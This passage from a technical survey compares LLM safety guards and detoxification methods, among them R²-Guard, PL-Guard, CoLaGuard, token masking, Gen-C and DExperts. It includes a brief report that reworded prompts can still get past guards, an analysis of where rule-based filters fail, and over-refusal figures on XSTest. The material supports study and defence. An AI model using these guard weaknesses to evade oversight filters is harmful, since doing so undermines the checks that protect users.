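The rules add almost no delay. Llama Guard took 1.34 seconds per text, and R²-Guard with Llama Guard included took 1.35. A lighter version without Llama Guard took 0.4 seconds and scored 0.900 on ToxicChat. OpenAI's service was about as fast but scored 0.617. Kang and Li also found that deliberately altered prompts were less likely to get past R²-Guard than past other guards, although some rewording attacks still often worked.

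One test of new categories started with a classifier for hate, then added classifiers for sexual content, harassment and violence, along with the matching rules. Accuracy stayed high on the categories covered at each stage, though the rule weights were not retrained. Each new category still needed its own working classifier, and all four are standard categories with existing classifiers.

### What rules cannot repair

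With direct rules alone, the sum over worlds reduces to a short formula for the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \frac{p_n}{1-p_n} \prod_i \frac{1}{1-p_i+p_i e^{-w_i}}$$

A direct rule can therefore multiply the odds by at most $1/(1-p_i)$. Suppose a text contains a coded insult, but the insult classifier gives it a score of only $p_i = 0.02$, and the direct estimate that the text is unsafe is 0.05. At a weight of 5.57, the rule raises that estimate only to 0.051. A larger weight would not help, because the classifier's low score limits how much the rule can raise the estimate.

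Such misses are common outside the usual categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guards on 27 types of risk drawn from the EU AI Act, using F1, which combines precision and recall. The average F1 was 0.002 for Microsoft's Azure service, 0.130 for the first Llama Guard and 0.283 for Amazon's Bedrock. Kang and Li argue that unforeseen categories are a minor problem because laws and company policies already list the harms to look for, but a filter still needs classifiers that can detect those harms.

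Classifiers that make the same mistake are also a problem, because the formula counts each score as separate evidence. The rule list includes self-harm categories from OpenAI, Llama Guard and Aegis. In the worked example, one self-harm score of 0.8 raised the unsafe probability to 0.64. A second score of 0.8, with its own rule of weight 3, raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.97. If all three classifiers wrongly flagged the phrase "this homework is killing me", the system would be almost certain that it was unsafe. Real learning could reduce the weights to allow for this overlap, but pseudo-learning can't because it draws the three scores independently.

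Weak scores also add up. If all 35 categories score 0.05 and the direct estimate is 0.1, direct rules with a weight of 5.57 raise that estimate to 0.40.

Some of the rules are also doubtful. One is that profanity implies an insult, which is false of "that was a damn good game". With a weight of 5.57, this rule alone raises the insult probability from 0.1 to 0.52 when the profanity score is 0.9. Another is that self-harm content is not sexual, although Kang and Li's own example combines the two.

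*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design. A language model estimates whether each of 16 statements, such as "the response refuses", is true, and a logic program combines the estimates. The system acts on the strongest single rule, so that many weak rules can't add up to a false alarm. If the system finds a problem, the base model rewrites its reply.

They tested it on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Harmful answers to unsafe prompts fell from 22.0% to 0.5%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 14.4%. Asking the same language model for an overall verdict gave 6.0% harmful answers and 5.2% refusals. Both methods took about 30 seconds per prompt.

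One of its errors shows how sound rules can fail. A user asked for another person's official record. The model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. The program multiplied these to get 0.006 and allowed the reply. The benchmark labeled the reply unsafe, but Chatterji and colleagues note that it was arguably safe because it directed the user to the right government office.

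### Guards that reason in text or in latent states

Some newer guard models use reasoning learned in training instead of fixed rules. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an explanation before its verdict. They report an average F1 about 21% above that of Llama Guard 3, which gives a verdict without one. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) found a gap of only 8 points, but they used a different mix of tests and a version of GuardReasoner without its final training stage. They also timed both guards against their own, CoLaGuard, on the same type of chip. All three models have 8 billion parameters.

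| Guard | Reasoning | Average F1 | Tokens per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 75.6 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| GuardReasoner | Written | 83.8 | 289.4 | 4.41 |
| CoLaGuard | Latent | 83.8 | 12.9 | 0.34 |

CoLaGuard reasons in latent states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally. It feeds its internal state back in as the next input six times, instead of generating a word and using that word as the input. Its training begins with written explanations and gradually replaces them with these latent steps. With the steps switched off, the trained model still scored 80.9, so most of its lead over Llama Guard 3 doesn't depend on them.

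Speed matters for steering because a filter has to score every draft. Scoring ten drafts one after another would take GuardReasoner 44 seconds and CoLaGuard 3.4 seconds.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) cut the time further by processing all the latent steps at once. Its guard reached a verdict in 0.07 seconds, while the text-reasoning model it learned from took 9.4 seconds. On one test set, the guard had an F1 score of 88.9 and the text-reasoning model had 89.1. The guard can produce a written explanation afterwards, but that explanation doesn't affect the decision. With R²-Guard, by contrast, a developer can trace a verdict to particular scores and rules, and edit them.

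Guards that reason in text can make it easier to add categories. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a model to read a written safety policy with each text, so a developer can add a category by describing it in the policy. On four datasets whose policies were not used in training, the best version judged safety correctly 93.1% of the time and named the right category 79.9% of the time. On the familiar datasets, it wrote only about 78 words per decision. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, report that a guard trained to reason from policies generalises well to new kinds of harm. But when Li and colleagues retrained RSafe on their own data, it named the right category at most 25% of the time on the unfamiliar datasets.

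None of these later papers includes R²-Guard in its comparisons, and R²-Guard's AUPRC scores can't be compared with their F1 scores. Neither approach clearly beats a simple classifier on text like the classifier's training data. ToxicChat-T5, a small classifier trained on the ToxicChat dataset, had an F1 of 82.2 on that dataset, compared with 83.7 for the guard by Islam and colleagues. In Kang and Li's tests, ToxicChat-T5 had an AUPRC of 0.885 on the same dataset, close to R²-Guard's 0.905, and took 0.06 seconds per text. Its average AUPRC over all six datasets was only 0.776.

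## What happens when toxic words are banned?

The filters described so far are applied only after the model has finished writing. A user with access to the model's probabilities can instead intervene at every token, most simply by banning a list of words. The target distribution then includes only texts with none of the listed words, which can be checked without a classifier. Sampling from this target is still hard, and the usual method produces texts with the wrong probabilities.

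### Token masking

The usual way to ban words is token masking. At each step, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and samples the next token from them. This takes no extra model calls. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), commercial services such as OpenAI's widely use this kind of step-by-step constraint.

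In the referee example, banning the insult changes nothing at the first step, because "fair" and "a" are both allowed. If the sampler draws "a", the mask removes the insult, leaving only "pro".

| Continuation | Base model | Masking | Conditioning on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair today | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| a pro | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.286 |
| a [insult] | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning gives "a pro" a probability of 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. Masking gives it 0.5, because all the insult's probability goes to the only permitted text that starts the same way. No sample contains a banned word, but "a pro" comes up nearly twice as often as it should.

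This happens with any text. Let $A_t$ be the total probability that the base model gives to permitted tokens at step $t$. Masking divides each token's probability by $A_t$, so it produces a permitted text $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_t A_t}$$

while the target is $p(x)/Z$, with the same $Z$ for every text. For "a pro", the product is $1 \times 0.4$. The more likely a banned word was at some step, the more masking boosts whatever replaces it. This is an unfortunate bias for detoxification, since a sentence that was heading for a slur may well stay hostile with a different last word.

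*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that masking leaves out the lookahead probability. In effect, masking sets this probability to 1 if any permitted continuation exists, even though the true value after "a" is 0.4.

The error can be large. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives equal probability to 17 valid strings of digits, only one of which starts with 0. Masking produces that string half the time instead of one time in 17. In ordinary prose the error is usually much smaller, because banned words have little probability at most steps and $A_t$ is close to 1. It should be largest after openings such as "full of", where the next word is likely to be an insult.

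### Words made of several tokens

A mask works on tokens, but many words consist of several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning the first token also bans "cat" and every other word that begins with that token.

One study tested this kind of ban on Gemma 3 12B, using lists of phrases that language models overuse in fiction. With 8,000 phrases on the list, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, as graded by GPT-5, and the text was repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. Lists of offensive words are much shorter, so they should do less damage. But the study banned tokens by giving them a bias of −100, which some commercial interfaces also allow. Customers who ban multi-token words this way will also block harmless words that share those tokens.

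Gehman and colleagues used a more careful filter on GPT-2, which blocks only the token that would complete a listed word. If "catatonic" is listed, the model can still write "cat" but has to finish the word some other way. The filter had little effect on toxicity. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.81. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.51 to 0.48 and toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.43.

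Backtracking avoids some of the damage to other words. When a banned phrase appears, Paech and colleagues' sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position, and draws again. In their tests it removed every listed phrase with no loss of quality, but frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69–96%. Backtracking also keeps everything before the phrase, so a sentence that begins "He's full of" still begins that way, and the bias towards near-insults remains.

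### Locally constrained resampling

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, try to sample from the true target. Their method, Gen-C, replaces the base model with a simpler distribution for which the sum over permitted texts is easy, then corrects for the difference:

1. Draw a complete draft $d$ from the base model, ignoring the ban.
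2. At each position, try every token in the vocabulary while keeping the rest of the draft fixed. The model's probabilities for these variants show how well each token fits there.
3. Treat the positions as independent. This gives a factorised distribution, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of its probabilities at each position: $\ell_d(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid d_{-i})$, where $d_{-i}$ is the draft without its $i$-th token.
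4. Condition this local distribution on the ban and draw a revised text $x$ from it.
5. Repeat to get several revised texts, give each a weight, and pick one with probability proportional to its weight.

Step 4 uses a constraint circuit, a network of AND and OR gates that represents the ban. Suppose a text has two positions, and the local distribution puts "cat" in the first with probability 0.2 and "atonic" in the second with probability 0.5. The text avoids "catatonic" if either the first token is "cat" and the second is not "atonic", or the first token is not "cat" and the second is anything.

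$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.9$$

This calculation works because the circuit has three properties. Each AND gate joins conditions on different positions (decomposability), so the program can multiply their probabilities. The two cases can't both be true (determinism), so it can add their probabilities without double counting. Each case covers both positions (smoothness), so the sum leaves nothing out. To draw a permitted text, the program picks the first case with probability 0.1/0.9 or the second with probability 0.8/0.9, then draws tokens that fit that case.

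In a longer text, the circuit only has to track how much of a listed word the latest tokens have spelt out. It can compute the total for the rest of the text once and reuse it for all beginnings that leave it in the same state, which the base model doesn't allow. The work depends on the size of the circuit, which for a word list is tiny compared with the number of possible texts.

The circuit can be large for complicated rules. Ahmed and colleagues kept theirs small by distinguishing only the 871 tokens that occur in listed words and treating all other tokens as one.

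### How the weights correct the sample

The revised texts obey the ban, but their probabilities come from the local distribution. The weight of a revised text is

$$w = \frac{p(x)\,\ell_x(d)}{p(d)\,\ell_d(x \mid \text{ban})}$$

The denominator is the probability of drawing the draft $d$ and revising it to $x$. Multiplying this probability by the weight gives $p(x)\,\ell_x(d)$, which sums to $p(x)$ over all drafts because the probabilities in $\ell_x$ sum to 1. So on average, the weights restore the base model's proportions among the permitted texts.

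In the referee example, the draft "fair today" stays unchanged, while "a pro" and "a [insult]" both lead to "a pro". Before weighting, each permitted text therefore comes up half the time, as with masking. Weights of 1 for "fair today" and 0.4 for "a pro" then change their probabilities to 0.714 and 0.286.

With few candidates, the correction is only partial. If there is only one, the method returns it whatever its weight, and "a pro" keeps its probability of 0.5. With five candidates, the number Ahmed and colleagues used for detoxification, the probability falls to 0.325, compared with 0.286 in the target.

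How quickly the error shrinks depends on how closely the local distribution resembles the target. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* describes the same limit for samplers that use masking to propose texts and then reweight them. Treating positions as independent also makes it hard to change two words together. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their method by turning "He's full of", followed by a swear word, into "He's full time employed". This revision would be rare, because "time" has to fit next to the old swear word and "employed" has to fit after "He's full of", and both are unlikely. Most revisions probably replace only the banned word, and the method then relies on other drafts that never came close to containing one.

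The local distribution also takes far more computation than masking. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 20-token draft has about 2.6 million variants to score. The weight requires a second set of variants around the revised text, which brings the total for five candidates to about 26 million. Ahmed and colleagues didn't have the computing power to score them all, so they considered only the most likely tokens at each position. Using 50 tokens per position, for example, would reduce that total to 10,000. This shortcut is a further approximation, because it leaves out rare replacements that the exact correction would include. The user also needs to score arbitrary text with the model, which isn't possible through an interface that returns only the top 20 tokens.

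Another approach pairs the ban with a hidden Markov model, which can sum over possible continuations directly but must be trained separately for each base model.

### What the detoxification experiment found

Ahmed and colleagues tested Gen-C on Llama 3 8B with 10,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating continuations of at most 20 tokens. They banned the profanity, slurs and swear words on a public list that Gehman and colleagues had used. They scored toxicity with Perspective, measured perplexity with Llama 3 70B, and averaged the results over five runs. The table includes figures for all prompts, taken from the 2024 preprint of *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*.

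| | Llama 3 8B | Token masking | Gen-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity, all prompts | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Toxicity probability, all prompts | 14.26% | 12.47% | 11.04% |
| Toxic prompts | 38.30% | 32.43% | 28.00% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 7.60% | 6.93% | 6.35% |
| Perplexity | 14.45 | 14.50 | 14.50 |

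On toxic prompts, masking lowered the toxicity probability by 5.9 percentage points and Gen-C by 10.3. Both methods enforce the same word list, so the difference suggests that toxicity also depends on which permitted texts a method returns, as the theory predicts. Some of the gap could instead arise because a model can spell a listed word with an unusual sequence of tokens, which a simple mask may miss. Gen-C converts each candidate to its standard tokens and gives it zero weight if it then breaks the ban.

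The paper gives no error bars for these results. About 2,200 of the 10,000 prompts should be toxic, which implies a standard error of about one percentage point for a single run. The 4.4-point gap between the two methods on toxic prompts is therefore probably real, while the 0.6-point gap on non-toxic prompts is less certain. The table's caption gives five continuations per prompt but the main text gives 25, so it is unclear how many each figure covers, and comparisons with other papers are unsafe.

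The most important missing baseline is rejection sampling, which redraws the whole text until it contains no listed word. This method is exact, and if 10% of drafts contained a listed word, it would take only 1.11 drafts on average. Constrained generation is more useful when valid texts are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, only 2 of 500 drafts from Llama 3.1 8B satisfied a formal grammar, so rejection sampling would need about 250 drafts for each valid one. Toxic words are probably far too rare in most continuations to justify thousands of extra model evaluations.

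Ahmed and colleagues tested a related baseline on finding the shortest route across a game map. The baseline, which draws many routes from the model and resamples them, found a shortest route 69.1% of the time, compared with 78.1% for Gen-C. They report no such comparison for toxicity.

### Training a model to avoid the words

The local distribution comes from the same researchers' earlier method, which changes the model itself. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) uses a circuit to compute the probability that variations on a draft obey the ban. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over drafts, so training makes listed words less likely.

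They applied the loss to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, together with SGEAT, a method that trains a model on its own non-toxic output. On toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 67.3% for GPT-2 to 35.7% with SGEAT alone and 20.1% with the added loss. Perplexity was 25.9, 28.7 and 28.1, respectively. Adding a mask to SGEAT instead gave a toxicity probability of 27.1%. Training against the words worked better than blocking them afterwards, probably because training can also make the phrases that lead to those words less common.

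The paper also reports that entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over alternatives, averaged 35 bits for the local distribution and 81 bits for GPT-2. The local distribution therefore covers only a small region around each draft. Within that region it was fairly accurate, with an average KL divergence of 4.8 bits from GPT-2.

### Why a word list is a poor definition of toxicity

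Even if a model is conditioned perfectly on a ban, the only guarantee is that the listed words won't appear. In the Llama experiment, 28% of toxic prompts still led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* cites earlier findings that offensive language often relies on implied stereotypes, which can be expressed without slurs. For example, a ban on swear words would not block "People like you always ruin the neighbourhood".

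Toxicity scores may also overstate how well word bans work. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers rely too much on swear words and slurs. If so, removing those words from a hostile sentence lowers its score more than it changes how toxic a reader finds it.

Word bans also miss variant spellings. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, found that models translating English into Czech produced other forms of the banned word instead. Training on word stems helped, but the problem remained in many cases. English has fewer word endings, but a list that contains only the singular of an insult still permits the plural and any misspelling.

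Masking can make misspelt variants of a banned word more common. Suppose the model follows "The referee was" with "a" with probability 0.5, and then writes the insult with probability 0.6, a misspelt version with probability 0.01 and "pro" with probability 0.39. The misspelling then makes up 0.5% of the base model's output. Conditioning on the ban raises this to 0.71%, and masking raises it to 1.25%.

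Word lists also block harmless text. These experiments use Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which the stock-photo company made for search suggestions and recommendations. Its makers call the list subjective and say they chose words by asking what they wouldn't want to suggest that people look at. That test is reasonable for a search box, but the list includes "sex", a word a model needs to answer health questions.

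*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) shows how much harmless text a list of banned words can catch. It studied C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, whose creators had removed every page that contained a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics, and the filter removed text in some minority dialects at much higher rates. Banning words from a model's output is milder than removing whole pages because the model can choose another word, but it affects the same subjects.

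The effect on fluency is also uncertain. Perplexity barely changed in the Llama 3 experiment, but *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) reported a sharp rise when it added a word filter to another steering method, SASA, on Llama 2. At the strongest setting, the toxic rate fell from 0.447 to 0.080 and perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. The test used particularly challenging prompts, where a filter probably has to override the model's word choice more often.

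Paech and colleagues suggest a softer ban for words with legitimate uses. It lowers a word's probability without setting it to zero, so the word can still appear when the context makes it very likely. Their example is "tapestry", which a model should avoid in most stories but use in an essay about tapestries. The softer ban works less well for insults, because a hostile prompt can make an insult just as likely as "tapestry" is in that essay.

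## Can a second model tell early that a sentence is turning toxic?

A word ban takes effect only when the base model is about to write a listed word, and by then the sentence may already be hostile. A guide model can act earlier by scoring each candidate for the next token. It is usually a smaller model, trained on text that people have labelled as toxic or non-toxic. A program combines its scores with the base model's probabilities and samples from the result. The guide's score replaces the lookahead probability $a(x_{\le t})$, which takes too much computation to get from the base model.

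The best-known designs date from 2019 to 2021, and they differ in how much their guides learn about endings.

### PPLM and gradients

PPLM changes the base model's internal state instead of scoring tokens one by one. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, trained a one-layer classifier to read toxicity from that state. At each step, PPLM does the following:

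1. The base model processes the prefix and stores numbers (keys and values) that it will consult when predicting later tokens.
2. The program computes a gradient, which shows how changing those numbers would change the classifier's toxicity estimate.
3. It shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the estimate, usually 3 to 10 times. A penalty keeps the new predictions close to the original ones.
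4. The base model predicts the next token from the altered numbers. The program blends this prediction with the original one and samples a token.

This requires access to the weights, and the classifier considers only one token ahead. On strings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output from GPT-2, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Among three one-word prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

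### FUDGE and the labelled ending

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, trains a classifier to predict the ending. It cuts each labelled training text after every token and gives each of the resulting prefixes the label of the whole text. A toxic comment of 20 tokens becomes 20 examples, all labelled toxic, even the one that contains only the first word. If $B(x_{\le t})$ is the classifier's estimate that the finished text will be non-toxic, the sampling rule is

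$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, B(x_{\le t})$$

This is the next-token rule with $B$ in place of $a$.

The classifier can learn from examples that label a harmless first word as toxic. Many texts share that word, and the classifier's best prediction is the share of them that end up non-toxic. In the referee example, the prefix "The referee was a" has a lookahead probability of 0.41. If raters' labels match the scores in that example, 41% of the training examples with this prefix are labelled non-toxic, so 0.41 is also the classifier's best prediction.

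The classifier can learn to predict how the base model will finish a sentence only if its training texts come from that model. Otherwise, it learns how other writers tend to finish. Yang and Klein trained their poetry and topic classifiers on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Medium, their base model. Their formality classifier learned from a separate collection of labelled English sentences, and toxicity classifiers usually learn from human comments, so both have this problem.

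In the poetry test, FUDGE completed a couplet with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and 0% for PPLM. One completion had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the model wrote "pretty clear" rather than just "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth.

Yang and Klein didn't test toxicity, though, and a rhyme is much easier to define than an insult. To save time, they also scored only the base model's 200 most likely tokens at each step, which is one reason they give that FUDGE can't guarantee the result.

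### GeDi and Bayes' rule

A classifier like FUDGE's needs a separate evaluation for each candidate token. GeDi avoids this by using a language model as the classifier. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained one model to write both toxic and non-toxic text, depending on a label at the start. Running it once with each label gives two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. If $c$ is the non-toxic label, Bayes' rule turns them into a classification:

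$$P(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid c)^{k/t}}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(x_{\le t} \mid c')^{k/t}}$$

Here $c'$ runs over both labels, and $k$ is a scale that the model learns. The program then samples from

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, P(c \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

with $\omega = 30$, after removing tokens that the guide scores poorly.

Neither exponent comes from Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues divide by the length $t$ because this made results more robust for texts of different lengths, but the division also weakens the guide as the text grows. Suppose $k = 1$, both labels start out equally likely, and the first 19 tokens fit both equally well. If the 20th token is 100 times more likely under the toxic label, the non-toxic probability should fall from 0.5 to 0.01 under Bayes' rule. With the length correction, it falls only to 0.44. Raising the scores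 to the 30th power restores most of the effect, leaving this token with about 2.6% of its weight relative to a neutral one.

The large exponent can also magnify small differences in the guide's probabilities. In early tests, GeDi's detoxification guide sometimes ended texts in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the guide could not assign a high non-toxic probability to a text until it was finished. If the non-toxic probability is 0.99 for stopping and 0.95 for continuing, exact conditioning multiplies the odds of stopping rather than continuing by only 1.04, while an exponent of 30 multiplies them by 3.4. Krause and colleagues fixed the problem by manually adding a bias that corresponds to a starting assumption that the text is 88% likely to be non-toxic.

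### DExperts and a worked step

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate guides. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the anti-expert). At each step, the program adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

Equivalently, it multiplies each token's base probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$, where $P^+$ is the expert's probability for that token and $P^-$ is the anti-expert's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The toxicity experiments used $\alpha = 2$.

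Suppose three tokens could follow "The new neighbours are".

| Token | Base logit | Expert | Anti-expert | New logit | Base probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.258 | 0.614 |
| loud | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.426 | 0.372 |
| [insult] | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.8 | 0.316 | 0.014 |

For the insult, the difference between the guides is −1.5, so its logit falls by 3. For "loud", the difference is zero, so its logit stays at 1.5, and its probability falls only because "friendly" has become more likely.

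Both guides were trained on online comments, and subtracting their logits cancels what such comments have in common. Krause and colleagues found the same advantage in tests of sentiment. A model fine-tuned on film reviews tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it generated text itself, but when used as a guide, it changed the tone of book passages without turning them into film reviews.

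DExperts keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%, before applying the guides. This protects fluency, but if every remaining token leads to hostile text, the guides can't restore a better token that was removed.

### What the guides estimate

FUDGE learns directly from prefixes paired with endings, while GeDi and DExperts compare how probable the text so far is as toxic writing and as non-toxic writing. With perfect models, this comparison would also predict the ending, because an opening that often leads to abuse would be more common in toxic comments. But language models learn to predict every token, and most tokens reveal little about toxicity, so the guides may pick up differences in topic or dialect instead. To counter this, Krause and colleagues added a training loss that rewards the guide for classifying whole texts correctly.

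DExperts would not sample from the target distribution even with perfect guides. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $P^+/P^-$ is proportional to the odds of a non-toxic ending, $a/(1-a)$, whereas the exact rule multiplies by $a$. In the referee example, the lookahead probability is 0.98 for "fair" and 0.41 for "a", so the odds are 49 and 0.69. The exact rule gives "a" a probability of 29.5%. DExperts with perfect guides would give it 1.4% at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.02% at $\alpha = 2$. The harmless "a pro" would almost never be generated, like the insult, much as with best-of-n. Real guides are less certain, which makes the overcorrection smaller.

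Errors also compound as the text grows. If FUDGE steers every token, it produces a finished text with probability

$$q(x) = p(x)\,\frac{B(x)}{B(\text{prompt})}\,\prod_t \frac{B(x_{<t})}{\bar B(x_{<t})}$$

where $\bar B(x_{<t})$ is the average score after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For the exact lookahead probability, a prefix's score always equals this average, so the product is 1. A learned classifier has no such guarantee. If its score were 5% above the average at every step along some text, that text would be 2.7 times too likely after 20 tokens and about 17,000 times too likely after 200. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but the usual test on RealToxicityPrompts stops at 20 tokens and would miss most of this problem. Some simpler models avoid it because they can compute the lookahead sum exactly.

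### What the early experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared three of these methods on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (1,000 for PPLM because it was slow). The times are for generating one continuation of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
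| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

PPLM barely reduced toxicity on these ordinary prompts and took about 270 times as long as the base model. DExperts reduced it most. When the non-toxic expert generated text alone, the toxicity probability was still 0.464, so most of the gain comes from the contrast between the guides. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining models directly works better than using them to estimate class probabilities, but they didn't test FUDGE.

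Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. One reason is that the raters compared single continuations, while toxicity probability is based on the worst of 25 continuations.

GeDi did better in its own paper, where a guide with 345 million parameters steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Raters scored 100 samples per model, and average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale of 1 to 3. Their scores for writing quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4, although GeDi's perplexity was more than double the base model's in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests also used different prompts and sampling settings. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT-2 XL alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

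Training the guides took fairly little compute. On one graphics card, the large expert took about 14.5 hours, the large anti-expert 1.6 hours, and the small pair about three hours in total. Guides trained for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments already matched GeDi. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, a commercial model, through an interface that returned the 100 most likely tokens, and its toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Today's interfaces return fewer tokens, which would make this harder.

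The absolute numbers are now dated, but researchers still use the idea of subtracting one small model from another. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes proxy tuning, which adapts a large model to a new field by adding to its predictions the change that fine-tuning made to a small model's predictions.

### Using the base model as its own guide

More recent methods reduce the cost by reusing the base model. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, left the model's weights fixed and learned 100 artificial input tokens that make it write toxic text. The same model therefore serves as both base and guide, and its training needs no non-toxic examples. The program combines their probabilities rather than their logits:

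$$P = P_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{toxic}})$$

It clips the results to between 0 and 1 and rescales them. With $\alpha = 5$, the setting in the experiments, a token gets a probability of zero if the toxic version makes it at least 1.2 times as likely as the base model does. The method therefore bans different tokens in different contexts. In the neighbours example, with the anti-expert as the toxic version, the insult would get 0, "friendly" 0.38 and "loud" 0.62.

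On GPT-2 Large, expected maximum toxicity was 0.254, toxicity probability was 0.115 and perplexity was 27.54. These are better than DExperts' figures, but the baseline figures are identical to those from 2021, and Perspective may have changed in between. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* warns about such changes and lists an expected maximum toxicity of 0.327 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, compared with the earlier 0.527.

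Small guides were less effective on much larger models. Among the steered pairs of Llama 2 models that Niu and colleagues tested, toxicity was highest when the 7-billion-parameter model steered the 70-billion-parameter one. This matters for DExperts too, because its main attraction was that small guides could steer a large model.

*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* introduces self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), which needs no second language model. SASA runs about two million labelled comments through the base model and records the model's internal representation at the last token of each. A formula then gives the boundary that best separates toxic from non-toxic comments, without iterative training. During generation, SASA measures how far each candidate token would put the text on the safe side of the boundary. It rescales these distances to sum to one,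 multiplies them by a strength $\beta$ and adds them to the logits.

The paper proves that this rule is the best trade-off between safety and closeness to the base model, but only for one token at a time. SASA fits its boundary to finished comments but applies it to unfinished text, so it mostly measures the toxicity of what the model has already written. The representation may also carry some information about what comes next, since the model uses it to predict the next token.

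The main comparison is with reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes, adjusts token probabilities using a separate reward model. On prompts chosen because they reliably provoke toxic text, the results for Llama 2 7B at the strongest setting were:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.28 | 2.9 |
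| RAD | 0.481 | 0.499 | 7.33 | 5.6 |
| SASA | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.20 | 3.1 |

SASA's advantage is less clear on non-toxic prompts. RAD reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA reached 0.188 at 7.01. SASA could lower toxicity to 0.101, but only at a still higher perplexity, so its main advantage is speed.

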